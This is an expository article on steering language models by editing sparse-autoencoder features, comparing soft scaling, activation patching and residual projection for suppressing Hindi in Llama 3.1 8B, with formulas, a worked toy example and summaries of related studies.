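# Soft scaling, activation patching and residual projection for steering language models

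## What is a feature, and what does it mean to edit one?

Suppose a language model is answering a question in Hindi, and someone wants it to use less Hindi without damaging the answer's facts and grammar or the model's understanding of the question. A prompt instruction or further training might work, but training costs more and changes the model permanently. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs and leaves its weights alone, so the old behaviour returns as soon as the edit stops. The method depends on something inside the model representing "this text is Hindi", and on someone being able to find it.

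### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta used in much of the work on this subject, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

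Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of ways to edit models from the inside, write each layer's work as two additions. An attention block moves information between tokens and adds its output to the stream, then a feed-forward block works on each token separately and adds its own. With some normalisation steps left out, the stream x at layer l becomes

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l}) + \text{ffn}\big(x^{l} + \text{attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

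Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of overwriting it, so its output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. An edit at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer.

A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "this is Hindi" or "this is a question". The working assumption, which may not hold for some properties, is that each feature corresponds to one direction in the residual stream. The 4,096 numbers at each token form a vector, and its component along a particular unit vector d measures how strongly the model represents the token as Hindi. This direction need not match any single one of the 4,096 numbers. Models seem to store many more features than they have numbers by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another, which is called superposition. Because the angles are not exactly right angles, a push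 along one direction also moves the vector slightly along others.

To recover the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network attached to one layer of the model. Its encoder takes the residual vector x and computes a feature activation z for every feature in its dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

Here W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its activation:

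$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

Training rewards the SAE for keeping the rebuilt vector close to the original and for using few features at a time. In a made-up example, a Hindi token might have an activation of 10 for a Hindi feature, 4 for a question feature, and zero for nearly everything else. Llama Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, includes SAEs with 32,768 features per layer, eight for every number in the residual stream. The number of features active at once varies by language. *Inside Tiny Aya*, a Cohere Labs study of a model built for more than 70 languages, counted about 103 active features on the average Hindi token and about 645 on the average Irish one.

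The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly. The difference, x minus its reconstruction, is the reconstruction error, and it may still contain information about Hindi. Zhang and colleagues also warn that small errors can build up through later layers, so that a model running on reconstructed vectors behaves differently from the original model even before any edit.

### Finding the feature for a language

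An SAE's features come without labels. To find the language features among tens of thousands of candidates, researchers feed the model the same sentences in several languages and look for features that are much more active in one language than in the others. The sentences usually come from FLORES-200, a collection with translations into 200 languages. Wang and Koehn (2026) explain in *Strengthening Target-Language Features* that parallel sentences keep the meaning roughly constant. A feature for weather should be about equally active in every version of a sentence about rain, so it cancels out when researchers subtract one language's activations from another's.

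Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, turned this into a score. For a feature s and a language L,

$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where μ is the feature's mean activation on text in L and γ is the average of its mean activations in the other languages. They computed it from the first 100 items of FLORES-200 in ten languages, for Gemma 2 2B and 9B (two open models from Google) and for Llama 3.1 8B. In most languages one feature stood far above the rest, and the top one was usually enough to capture the language. Some languages had a strong second feature as well.

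Other groups select features differently. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, used 1,000 parallel sentences in six languages and took the median activation over the tokens of each sentence, which rules out features that fire on only a few tokens. Wang and Koehn averaged over tokens and then over 500 sentence groups, and ranked features by the absolute size of the difference, so their ranking also includes features that are unusually inactive in a language. Only the unusually active features are useful for suppressing Hindi.

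Language-specific features are harder to find without parallel text, which isn't always available. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) used text in a single language and found that many of the most active features responded to punctuation or whitespace and were active in every language. They therefore also ran random token sequences through the model and discarded every feature that these consistently activated. In Llama 3.1 8B, this left fewer than five features per language. English had fewer than the other languages, and its top feature was barely active. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is mixed up with the model's general concepts, which would make it hard for an SAE to isolate. If so, amplifying English features would not work as neatly as suppressing Hindi ones.

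A language feature also responds to the context around a word, not just to the word itself. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write short sentences that ended in a noun, then swapped the noun for its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly than it did alone, and its own language's feature less strongly. An edit to a Hindi feature would therefore probably also affect the English words and foreign names in a Hindi sentence.

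None of these four groups included Hindi among its languages. The most direct evidence of a Hindi feature is on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing SAE features. It lists a feature at layer 1 of Llama 3.1 8B with the label "instances of the Hindi script or related terms" and one at layer 27 with the label "tokens in various Indic scripts or languages". GPT-4o mini wrote both labels from examples of text that activates each feature, so they are guesses. Still, judging by the second label, a feature that looks specific to Hindi when compared only with English text may also activate on Bengali and Tamil.

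High activation also proves little about what a feature does. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked for features that start a model translating. In Gemma 2 2B, they found 22 that passed their activation and consistency tests in all four combinations of source, target and prompt language that they tried. They then doubled each feature's activation, or set it to zero, and measured the change in COMET, a score from a neural network trained to grade translations much as people do. Only one feature had the expected effects in all four combinations. Doubling it raised COMET by 2.33 to 5.22 points, and zeroing it lowered COMET. The other 21 had effects that were small or varied in direction between combinations. The result in Gemma 3 4B was the same, one feature out of 22. The study tested translation features, but language features are likewise only candidates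 until someone edits them and the output changes in the expected way.

### Three edits and the plan to compare them

You can edit a feature in several ways. Soft scaling multiplies its current activation by a chosen factor, so a factor of 0.4 changes an activation of 10 to 4. Activation patching replaces activations in the run producing Hindi (the recipient run) with activations recorded while the model processed a different input, such as the same question in English (the donor run). Residual projection removes the entire component along the feature's direction from the residual stream.

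The idea of comparing these three methods on one language comes from Srinivas Raghav's blog post *peeking inside how llama-3 understands hindi*. The post lays out a research plan for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as a check that the findings aren't peculiar to Llama. Its questions deserve attention, but it is an undated post on a personal blog and reports no results, so Raghav's expectations are not findings.

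Raghav would train his own SAEs on layers 10–20 and 28–32, each with 32,000 to 64,000 features, of which about 64 could be active per token. He would run Hindi and English text through them, rank features by the difference in activation between the two languages and by a gradient-based estimate of their influence on the output, and have a second language model draft a label for each feature from its top examples. He would keep only features that change the output when he turns them down, the kind of check that Nguyen and colleagues show is necessary. A "soft dial" would then scale each feature from 1.0 to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 times its normal activation. Activation patching would put English activations into a Hindi run "to see if hindi disappears", and residual projection would remove the feature's direction. Raghav adds a fourth edit, a "gated toggle" that shuts the feature off inside the SAE,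 which is equivalent to soft scaling with a factor of zero.

The search compares Hindi only with English, so it can't distinguish a Hindi feature from a general Indic one, like the feature at layer 27. Raghav plans to repeat key tests on Bengali, which should reveal the difference, but only after choosing the features.

The plan has three hypotheses behind it:

- The removal hypothesis is that turning off the Hindi features sends the whole model off the rails, with repetition or broken text, because languages are too tightly woven together to take one out.
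- The middle-layer hypothesis is that the middle layers are the main controls for Hindi.
- The hierarchy hypothesis is that different layers hold different kinds of information about Hindi, with script early, grammar in the middle and cues about the task late.

Raghav has since tried a version of the first one informally, and *the messy middle* describes output that lost much of its Hindi script but became repetitive or nonsensical.

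The outside evidence on the middle layers doesn't clearly support Raghav. When Zwirner and colleagues added language features to the residual stream with no prompt, steering worked far better in later layers than in early ones, with up to 88% of samples in the intended language. But they were adding a language, and the best layers for adding German may not be the best for removing Hindi. They tested steering strength on Llama 3.1 8B from layer 20 to layer 28, and most of that range falls in the gap between Raghav's two blocks. His plan covers that gap only with a quick sweep of all 32 layers. Neuronpedia's labels mention scripts at both layer 1 and layer 27, which is weak evidence against the hierarchy's placement of script in early layers, though two machine-written labels can't settle the question.

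### Measuring what an edit did

Raghav names five main measures. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, or, in his gloss, how surprised the model is. For a text of N tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big)$$

If the model gives each actual next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Deng et al. and Wong et al. report cross-entropy loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

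BLEU compares a translation with a human reference. It calculates what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word runs in the output also occur in the reference, averages these shares, and lowers the score if the output is too short. Scores run from 0 to 100. chrF does something similar with runs of characters and also measures how much of the reference the output covers. It suits Hindi because a wrong word ending affects only a few characters, whereas BLEU counts the whole word as wrong. Repetition rate is the share of the output that repeats earlier output, usually counted in runs of a few words. It has no standard definition, so two papers' figures may not be comparable. Finally, people would rate 50 cases per condition for fluency and meaning.

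Zwirner and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B translate English into German. With a plain instruction, 100% of outputs were in German and BLEU was 37.60. With an added SAE feature and no mention of German in the prompt, 97% were in German but BLEU was only 18.31. The steered translations were mostly right, but the model continued with meaningless text after the sentence had ended, which lowered the score. BLEU alone therefore understates how well the steered model translated.

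A deeper problem with Raghav's plan is that he treats perplexity spikes and falling translation scores as signs of a broken model, when a perfect edit would also cause both. If the model stops using Hindi as intended, perplexity on Hindi text will rise, and a flawless English answer will score close to zero against a Hindi reference. Evidence of real damage would have to come from repetition, human ratings, or perplexity on text in languages the edit wasn't meant to affect.

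Two further measures help distinguish these cases. Response-language fidelity is the share of answers in the requested language, and joint accuracy is the share that are both in that language and correct. Zwirner and colleagues took the measurements needed to calculate both when they gave Llama 3.1 8B questions in English and wanted answers in German. With steering alone, 38% of answers were in German and 71% of those were correct, for a joint accuracy of 27%. With steering and an instruction together, the share in German rose to 84% and joint accuracy to 60%. Accuracy among the German answers stayed at 71%, so that figure alone would not show the difference between the two methods.

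It is also possible to skip the finished answer and look at the model's probabilities for the next token. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities after the edit, Q, lie from those before it, P:

$$D(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

It is zero if the edit changed nothing. On prompts that have nothing to do with Hindi, zero is what one would hope for.

### Where the edits sit among other methods

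Zhang and colleagues' January 2026 survey sorts steering methods into three families. Amplitude manipulation changes the size of some internal quantity during a run by ablating it (setting it to zero or to its average), patching in a value from another context, or scaling it. Targeted optimisation retrains a small part of the weights. Vector arithmetic adds a chosen direction to the residual stream or to the weights. Soft scaling and activation patching belong to amplitude manipulation. Residual projection fits less neatly. It is a kind of ablation, but it works on a direction in the residual stream, and the survey classifies one such method as vector arithmetic. That method removes a single vector to stop a model from refusing harmless requests.

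Zhang and colleagues also point out that researchers use ablation and patching for diagnosis as well as control. Zeroing a Hindi feature is the same operation whether the goal is to find out if the model needs it or to keep Hindi out of the answers. But the diagnostic experiment succeeds if the result is informative, even if the output is garbage.

The survey rates both amplitude manipulation and vector arithmetic as "moderate" in strength and "moderate" in side effects. It attributes the risk from amplitude manipulation to features that carry more than one meaning. Each one-word rating covers a whole family of methods, so the ratings don't distinguish soft scaling from patching, which belong to the same family.

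## How do the three edits differ mathematically?

A little algebra draws the distinctions that the survey's ratings miss. Let h be the residual stream vector at one token (the x of the earlier equations), with d the feature's unit direction and z its activation, as before. Every edit to a single feature then has the form

$$h' = h + c\,d$$

All three methods move the vector along the same line. They differ only in how they set the number c:

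$$\text{scaling: } c = (s-1)z \qquad \text{one-feature patch: } c = z_{\text{donor}} - z \qquad \text{projection: } c = -(h\cdot d)$$

Scaling by a factor s takes the activation from z to sz, so the stream changes by the difference, c = sz − z. With an activation of 10 and a factor of 0.4, c is −6. A one-feature patch works the same way, with the donor's activation in place of sz. Projection subtracts the whole component h·d, which leaves a vector at right angles to d. It doesn't use z, so it doesn't need an SAE's encoder, even if an SAE supplied the direction.

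Because d has length 1, the size of c is also the distance the vector moves. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) applies this to a whole text. It zeroes a feature by adding −zd at every position after the first, so the squared size of the whole edit is the sum of z² over those positions. Zeroing a feature that is active on three tokens out of a hundred therefore changes the vectors at only those three tokens. For projection, the corresponding sum is of (h·d)², which is rarely exactly zero at any position.

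On a single token where the feature is active, the methods are interchangeable. Projection gives the same result as scaling by

$$s = 1 - \frac{h\cdot d}{z}$$

and a patch gives the same result as scaling by the donor's activation divided by z. The difference shows up across tokens, because each method varies c in its own way. Scaling moves the most strongly Hindi tokens furthest, patching depends on a second text, and projection depends on everything else in the vector.

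Scaling therefore can't switch a feature on. If z is zero, c is zero for every factor, so doubling an inactive Chinese feature in English text does nothing. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, wanted English prompts to continue in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French, so they added a fixed offset to the activation, equal to the feature's mean activation in the target language minus its mean in English. Here, c equals that offset on every token, regardless of z.

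Chou and colleagues decode only the change in the activations and add it to the original vector, which is what h + cd describes. This is the right way to put the edit back into the model, because decoding the full set of edited activations and replacing h with the result discards the reconstruction error. Losing that error can do a lot of damage. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) replaced the layer 2 vectors of Pythia-70M, a very small model, with their reconstructions, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40.

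### Why projection removes more than the feature

The residual vector is the decoder's sum plus the reconstruction error e:

$$h = b_{dec} + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$$

Take the dot product with the Hindi direction, and call that feature number 1. Since d₁ has length 1,

$$h\cdot d_1 = z_1 + \sum_{i\neq 1} z_i\,(d_i\cdot d_1) + b_{dec}\cdot d_1 + e\cdot d_1$$

Scaling to zero subtracts only the first term, while projection subtracts all four, so the two edits differ by the sum of the last three. When the Hindi feature is inactive at a token (z₁ = 0), scaling changes nothing, but projection still subtracts the overlap, bias and error terms.

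The gap can be larger than it would be for random directions, because an SAE's directions aren't random. If Hindi and Bengali have similar directions, for example, projecting out Hindi also removes much of Bengali. With random directions, the gap would usually be small. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/64, so a hundred other active features of equal strength, with overlaps of random sign, would add up to roughly a sixth of one feature's activation. The bias term is also the same on every token, so it can't average out over a text.

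The error can also be large. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) measured fidelity, defined as 1 minus the length of the error divided by the length of h, at the last token of a prompt. Fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 across layers in Gemma 3 4B, but only 0.26 to 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, where the error was about half to three-quarters as long as h. They call the error "invisible to any feature-level manipulation", which includes scaling and one-feature patching. Projection does remove the part of the error that lies along d, which is an advantage if the SAE has missed some of the Hindi.

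The gap can also be negative. *SASFT* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a method for training models not to slip into another language, uses the encoder's value before ReLU because vectors can have meaningful negative components along a feature's direction. Scaling leaves a token with a negative component unchanged, since its activation is zero. Projection raises the component to zero, which slightly pushes the token towards the language that the edit was meant to remove.

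### A worked example

A toy model has two features, a residual stream of two numbers, and no bias or error. The Hindi direction is (1, 0) and the formal-register direction is (0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is 0.6. Two random directions in a real model would overlap much less, but the larger overlap makes the effect easy to see.

A formal Hindi token with a Hindi strength of 5 and a register strength of 2 is 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6). An equally formal English token is (1.2, 1.6), so its first number isn't zero even though the token contains no Hindi.

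| Edit | Hindi token (6.2, 1.6) becomes | English token (1.2, 1.6) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling to 0.4 | (3.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Scaling to 0 | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Projection | (0, 1.6) | (0, 1.6) |
| Patching in the whole English vector (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Subtracting a fixed 5 along the Hindi direction | (1.2, 1.6) | (−3.8, 1.6) |

Scaling to zero turns the Hindi token into exactly the English one, with its register intact. Projection removes another 1.2 along the Hindi direction, which on this token is equivalent to scaling by −0.24. If a later layer measures register by taking the dot product with (0.6, 0.8), the result is 2 after scaling to zero and 1.28 after projection. Projection causes the same drop on the English token, which had no Hindi feature to remove. In general, projection reduces another feature's own contribution to such a measurement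 by a fraction equal to the square of the overlap, which is 36% here and 1% for an overlap of 0.1.

Whether the model loses register depends on how its later layers read it. The same dot product gives 5 on the unedited Hindi token, because the Hindi component adds 3. A layer that instead multiplied the second number by 1.25 and ignored the first would get 2 before and after every edit in the table except the whole-vector patch. The algebra gives only what each edit removes from the vector, so finding out whether the model was using it takes an experiment.

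The example so far, in which scaling looks better, assumed a perfect encoder. Suppose the encoder gives 4 for the Hindi token instead of 5. Scaling to zero then subtracts 4 and leaves (2.2, 1.6), which still contains one unit of Hindi. In the four-term equation, the unit the encoder missed is the SAE's error. Projection still gives (0, 1.6) because it doesn't use the encoder. Such underestimates are a natural risk because the training loss that Cunningham and colleagues describe penalises the size of the activations as well as the reconstruction error.

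The encoder can also detect Hindi in English text. A simple encoder that took h·d, subtracted 1.2 and applied ReLU would give the correct values for both tokens in the table. But for a very formal English token with a register strength of 4 (h = (2.4, 3.2)), it would output 1.2 units of Hindi, and scaling to zero would remove them. Scaling therefore leaves English text unchanged only where the encoder correctly outputs zero.

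Each transformer block first rescales its input to a standard length, so even an edit that removes exactly the Hindi makes everything else in the vector larger. The Hindi token has a length of about 6.4, which falls to 2 after scaling to zero and to 1.6 after projection. Once the next block has rescaled the vector, scaling makes its second number about three times as large as it would have been without the edit, and projection makes it about four times as large. The effect should be weaker in a real vector, because one feature usually makes up much less of it.

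### Whole vectors and several directions

Whole-vector patching isn't an edit along one direction. It replaces everything at that token:

$$h' = h_{\text{donor}}$$

In the table, activation patching halves the register because the donor happened to be half as formal, not because the directions overlap. A one-feature patch from the same donor would copy only the Hindi activation, which is zero, and leave the register at 2.

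Cunningham and colleagues extend the one-feature patch to a chosen set of features F:

$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in F} \big(z_{j,\text{donor}} - z_j\big)\, d_j$$

They ran the model on two versions of a sentence about Alice and Bob, one with Bob changed to Vanessa, and copied activations from one run to the other, position by position. This works if the two versions line up token for token. A Hindi question and its English translation usually differ in word order and number of tokens, so a token in one has no obvious counterpart in the other. Qian and Scherrer avoid this problem by patching only the last token of the prompt, which is the same template token in both runs.

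They also vary what goes in. The donor vector can come from the same text in another language direction, from an unrelated text, or from an average over many texts. Averaging shortens the vector, since components that point different ways in different texts partly cancel. They therefore stretch the average back to the typical length of a single donor:

$$h_{\text{donor}} = \gamma\,\bar{h}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert h_j\rVert}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert}$$

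Without that correction, a failed patch might only mean that the donor was too weak.

Projection extends to several directions as well. If the columns of a matrix U are unit vectors at right angles to one another, then

$$h' = h - \lambda\, U U^{\top} h$$

multiplies the part of h that lies in their span by 1 − λ. A strength λ of 1 removes that part, 0.6 leaves 40% of it, and anything above 1 reverses it. With a single direction, λ = 0.6 looks a lot like scaling to 0.4, but it scales h·d where soft scaling scales z. On the Hindi token it gives (2.48, 1.6) instead of (3.2, 1.6).

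Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) use this form in *When Less Language is More* to separate language from reasoning. (They print the product as UᵀU, which only fits if U stores its directions as rows.) At each layer, they average the final-token vectors of many inputs in each language and put the averages side by side in a matrix. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a matrix, helps split it into one component that all the languages share and a few at right angles to it that tell them apart, which become U. U covers the differences among all the languages in the sample, so projecting it out edits language in general and can't edit Hindi alone.

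Applying the one-direction formula twice doesn't fully remove two features when their directions overlap. Removing Hindi from (6.2, 1.6) leaves (0, 1.6). Removing register from that leaves about (−0.77, 0.58), which has a Hindi component again, now negative. The result also depends on the order of removal. Building U from the two directions first avoids both problems, though in this two-dimensional example it leaves only the zero vector. Scaling several features also avoids them if all the activations are computed from the original vector.

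Each of these formulas describes an edit at one layer, so later layers can write Hindi back into the stream after any of the edits, even a projection that sets the component to exactly zero. Zhao and colleagues define their projection to apply at every layer by default, but their main experiments remove the language component in middle layers and restore it in higher ones.

### When the edits coincide

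Patching one feature from a donor run in which it is inactive is the same as scaling it to zero, since c is 0 − z in both cases. A Hindi feature is usually inactive in an English donor run. In that case, Raghav's "gated toggle" and a one-feature version of his English-to-Hindi patch would be the same experiment. Patching differs from scaling the feature to zero only when the donor's activation isn't zero or the patch covers other features too.

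Whole-vector patching reduces to a one-feature patch if the two runs differ only in that feature. In the example, the donor would have to be (1.2, 1.6), an English token of the same formality. Real translations differ in too many other ways for this to happen exactly.

Projection gives the same result as scaling to zero when the last three terms of the dot product add up to zero. This can happen without each term being zero, but terms that cancel on one token probably won't cancel on the next.

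Cunningham and colleagues' "less-than-rank-one ablation" is the same edit as scaling a feature to zero. It lowers the vector along the feature's direction d only until the feature stops being active. Their encoder uses the same directions as their decoder, so the feature's activation z is ReLU(h·d + b), where b is the feature's encoder bias. Subtracting zd lowers h·d by exactly z, which brings the expression inside the ReLU to zero and leaves a component of −b along d. In the worked example, the simple encoder had a bias of −1.2, and scaling left a component of 1.2.

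In an SAE with separate encoder weights, subtracting zd may lower the encoder's value by more or less than z. If you run the encoder again on the edited vector, the Hindi feature may still be active.

### Scaling a centred projection

A method from October 2025 joins scaling to projection. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev (2025), in *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching*, wanted to stop models from drifting out of English after a prompt that mixed English with another language. They ran parallel translations through two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B, and pooled the vectors of nearly all the tokens. They then took the first principal component v, the direction along which the pooled vectors vary most, and expected it to represent language. In the last two layers, they edited every token by

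$$h' = h + k\,\big((h-\bar{h})\cdot v\big)\,v$$

where h̄ is the mean of the pooled vectors and k is the strength. (They write s for k, but their s is not a scaling factor in the sense used here.) The formula measures how far the token lies from the mean along v and multiplies that distance by 1 + k. With k = −0.6 the distance shrinks to 40%, as in soft scaling. With k = −1 it falls to zero, which is a projection, except that the token ends up at the mean and not at zero.

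The effect of a given strength depends on where the mean lies. In the worked example, the mean of the Hindi and English tokens is (3.7, 1.6). A strength of −1 moves both tokens there, leaving each with 2.5 units of Hindi. A strength of −2 moves the Hindi token to the English token's position at (1.2, 1.6). Goncharov and colleagues searched for the best strength for each model and language pair, and every negative value they chose was beyond −2, ranging from −2.2 to −5.0. This fits the geometry, since the edit has to move a token past the mean to change its language along this axis.

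At −2, the same arithmetic moves the English token to (6.2, 1.6), which makes it Hindi. This suggests that once the model had switched to English, the edit should have started pushing it back. Yet Goncharov and colleagues report much less language mixing in the text that Llama generated, and the formula doesn't explain why.

The best value for Qwen on English and Hindi was +5.0, which pushes tokens six times as far from the mean. The researchers suspect that the largest variation for that pair came from something other than language. Principal component analysis finds variation regardless of its source, so a direction found this way needs the same causal testing as an SAE feature. They also warn that small changes in strength can turn fluent text into repetition.

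A different centre brings the method much closer to soft scaling. Use a factor s and let m be any chosen centre:

$$h' = h + (s-1)\,\big((h-m)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

If m and s are both zero, this is plain projection. If m is the average vector for English text, (h − m)·d subtracts the bias and the typical overlap from other features, leaving roughly z. In the example, with m at (1.2, 1.6), the Hindi token's distance from m along d is 5, so a factor of 0.4 gives (3.2, 1.6), the same result as soft scaling. The English token in the table doesn't move. But a less formal English token at (0.6, 0.8) would move to (1.2, 0.8) under a factor of zero, because its overlap with Hindi is below the average. The centred version needs no encoder, but it scales every departure from the average along d as if it were Hindi.

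### One name, several edits

Researchers use the names of these edits loosely, and the same word in two papers can refer to different formulas. "Directional ablation" is the worst case. Deng and colleagues, in their study of language-specific features, use it for true projection, as do Wong and colleagues. In *SASFT*, published the same year with the same first author, Deng and colleagues use the same term and cite the same two earlier papers for it, but the formula is

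$$h' = h - \lambda d$$

This subtracts a fixed amount λ, however much of the feature the token contains. In the last row of the table, subtracting 5 is exactly right for the Hindi token but leaves the English one at (−3.8, 1.6), with a Hindi strength of −5. *SASFT* limits this risk by applying the edit only to the token just before an unwanted switch to Chinese, where the Chinese feature tends to be unusually high. Applying the same formula to every token would give very different results from projection.

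"Scaling" has the same problem. For Nguyen and colleagues and for *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026), the study whose method they reproduced, it would be an accurate name. Both multiply the activation, though they call zeroing it "ablation" and doubling it "amplification". In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), the "scaling factor" α appears in a different formula:

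$$h' = h + \alpha\, z_{\max}\, d$$

Here z_max is the feature's highest value in a multilingual collection of texts. The formula adds the same vector, scaled by the factor, at every token, whether or not the feature is active there. A factor of 0.4 adds Hindi in this formula but removes 60% of it in soft scaling.

*Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues) uses "activation scaling" to mean multiplying whole activation vectors by learned numbers. Its example is making a model complete "Rome is in" with "Italy" instead of "France". Multiplying the Hindi token's whole vector by 0.4 would give (2.48, 0.64), reducing both the Hindi and register components by 60%.

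The term "patching" is also used for more than one operation. Besides replacing vectors, Qian and Scherrer use an "additive patch" that keeps the recipient's own vector and adds the difference between two averages, one over successful runs and one over failing runs. Most other researchers would call this difference a steering vector. When Qian and Scherrer "ablate" a set of SAE features, they subtract each feature's activation times its direction, which is the same as scaling the feature to zero.

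None of these names specifies which tokens to edit, and that choice varies just as much. Nguyen and colleagues edit only the last token of the prompt, while *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* describes adding the vector at every token, in several layers at once. Two experiments with the same c can therefore differ by hundreds in the number of vectors they edit.

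## What happens when a feature is turned down or up by degrees?

To scale a feature, you run the SAE's encoder on the residual vector, multiply the feature's activation by a factor, and add the decoded change to the vector before the model continues its computation. To edit a whole answer, you repeat this for every new token.

A dose curve plots an effect against the strength of the edit. Adding only the change is especially important here because it keeps the reconstruction error in the stream, so a factor of 1 leaves the model exactly as it was, as it should. Replacing the vector with the SAE's decoded version would drop that error, which would change the output even at a factor of 1 and distort every other point on the curve.

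Most experiments on language features add a multiple of a direction instead of multiplying the feature's activation, partly because multiplying can't switch on an inactive feature. Their results only partly apply to soft scaling.

### Multiplying a translation feature

Nguyen and colleagues come closest to Raghav's graded scaling, but they scale features for translating instead of features for a language. They used 98 examples to find candidate features and another 862 to test them. A candidate had to be active in more than 60% of cases with a mean activation above 10, so there was usually a nonzero activation to scale.

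Feature 5717 at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B and feature 2456 at layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B were the two that passed the doubling and zeroing test. Nguyen and colleagues then tried them in 23 combinations of source, target and prompt language. Doubling the Gemma 2 feature raised COMET in all 23, by 1.00 to 7.46 points. In Gemma 3, which translated better to begin with, the gain was significant in 19 and never exceeded 2.50 points. Zeroing lowered the score in all 23 combinations for Gemma 2 and in 22 for Gemma 3.

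Much of the change came from how often the model translated at all. Without any edit, 35.6% of Gemma 2's outputs on English-to-Chinese prompts written in English were empty, in the wrong language or too unclear for a language detector to identify. Doubling the feature cut that share to 21.9%, and setting it to zero raised the share to 52.9%. For a news passage about strikes in Germany, the unedited model described the passage in English before translating it. It went almost straight to the Chinese when the feature was doubled, and wrote only a one-sentence English summary when the feature was set to zero. But in another example, the model still translated the text with the feature at zero, after some remarks in English.

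Doubling the Gemma 2 feature barely changed scores for summarising or for finding names in text. This suggests the feature is specific to translation, but the model did so badly on most of these tasks that its scores had little room to fall.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the factor. COMET usually peaked at 2 or 3, then levelled off or dropped. They don't discuss factors between 0 and 1, the range where Raghav's dial would operate.

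Testing in both directions also exposed a misleading feature. Zeroing feature 273 at layer 12 of Gemma 3 lowered COMET by 10 to 20 points, at least three times as much as zeroing the feature that passed. Doubling it also lowered COMET, by 1.4 to 6.4 points, so the model probably needs this feature near its usual level for some more general purpose. An on/off test alone would have made it look like the model's main translation feature.

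### Letting training choose the factors

Stoehr and colleagues had already let gradient-based training choose the factors in 2024. They scaled whole activation vectors, with a separate learned number α for each location in the model and one dial β for all of them:

$$h' = (1 + \beta\alpha)\,h$$

One of their prompts claims that the capital of Germany is Paris and then asks for the capital. Turning β up to 1 should make the model prefer "Berlin", turning it down to −1 should make it prefer "Paris", and 0 leaves it alone. They trained and judged the factors on three criteria:

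- Effectiveness means that the preferred answer switches as intended at both ends of the dial.
- Faithfulness means that the probabilities of other tokens stay the same, as measured by the KL divergence between the edited and unedited model.
- Minimality means that the edit touches few locations, counted as the number of α values that differ from zero by at least 0.01.

The faithfulness measure covers the whole vocabulary, including the two answers, so a successful switch counts as a loss of faithfulness. This flaw will matter for language features too. A cleaner test would apply the same edit to unrelated prompts.

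Stoehr and colleagues compared their scaling factors with steering vectors trained at the same locations in GPT-2 Small. The two methods balanced effectiveness and faithfulness about equally well, but the factors changed the model in fewer places. Scaling also takes fewer parameters. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, one factor per layer and token adds up to 912 parameters, while steering vectors need 1,459,200.

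The simpler method did worse in one comparison on the capitals task. On unseen prompts, its factors fell short of a perfect switch by 1.57 on average (in the model's raw token scores), compared with 0.12 for steering vectors. A version that calculates each factor from the current activation vector reduced the shortfall to 0.30. All three methods did much worse when the wording of the prompt changed. The largest model tested had only 1.5 billion parameters, so these results don't show how learned factors would behave on a Hindi answer from Llama 3.1 8B.

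### Adding a language direction

Chou and colleagues ran 500 English prompts through Gemma 2 9B and, at one layer, shifted one feature by its usual offset for the target language. The model continued in the target language 97.8% of the time for Chinese, 93.8% for Japanese, 88.8% for Spanish and 85.2% for French. Edits in early layers had very little effect, and edits in layers 29 to 36 (of 42) best preserved the meaning in Spanish and French.

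An instruction-tuned version of the model did worse when asked to write in the language, with 35.6% of its outputs in Chinese and 78.6% in Spanish. The comparison flatters steering, however. Chou and colleagues measured meaning by how similar each output was to the prompt, and gave outputs in the wrong language a score of zero. Dividing the average similarity by the success rate gives the similarity among successful outputs, which for Chinese was about 0.52 with steering and 0.78 with prompting. Prompting failed more often, but its successes stayed closer to the prompt. (A model that merely translated the prompt would also score well here.)

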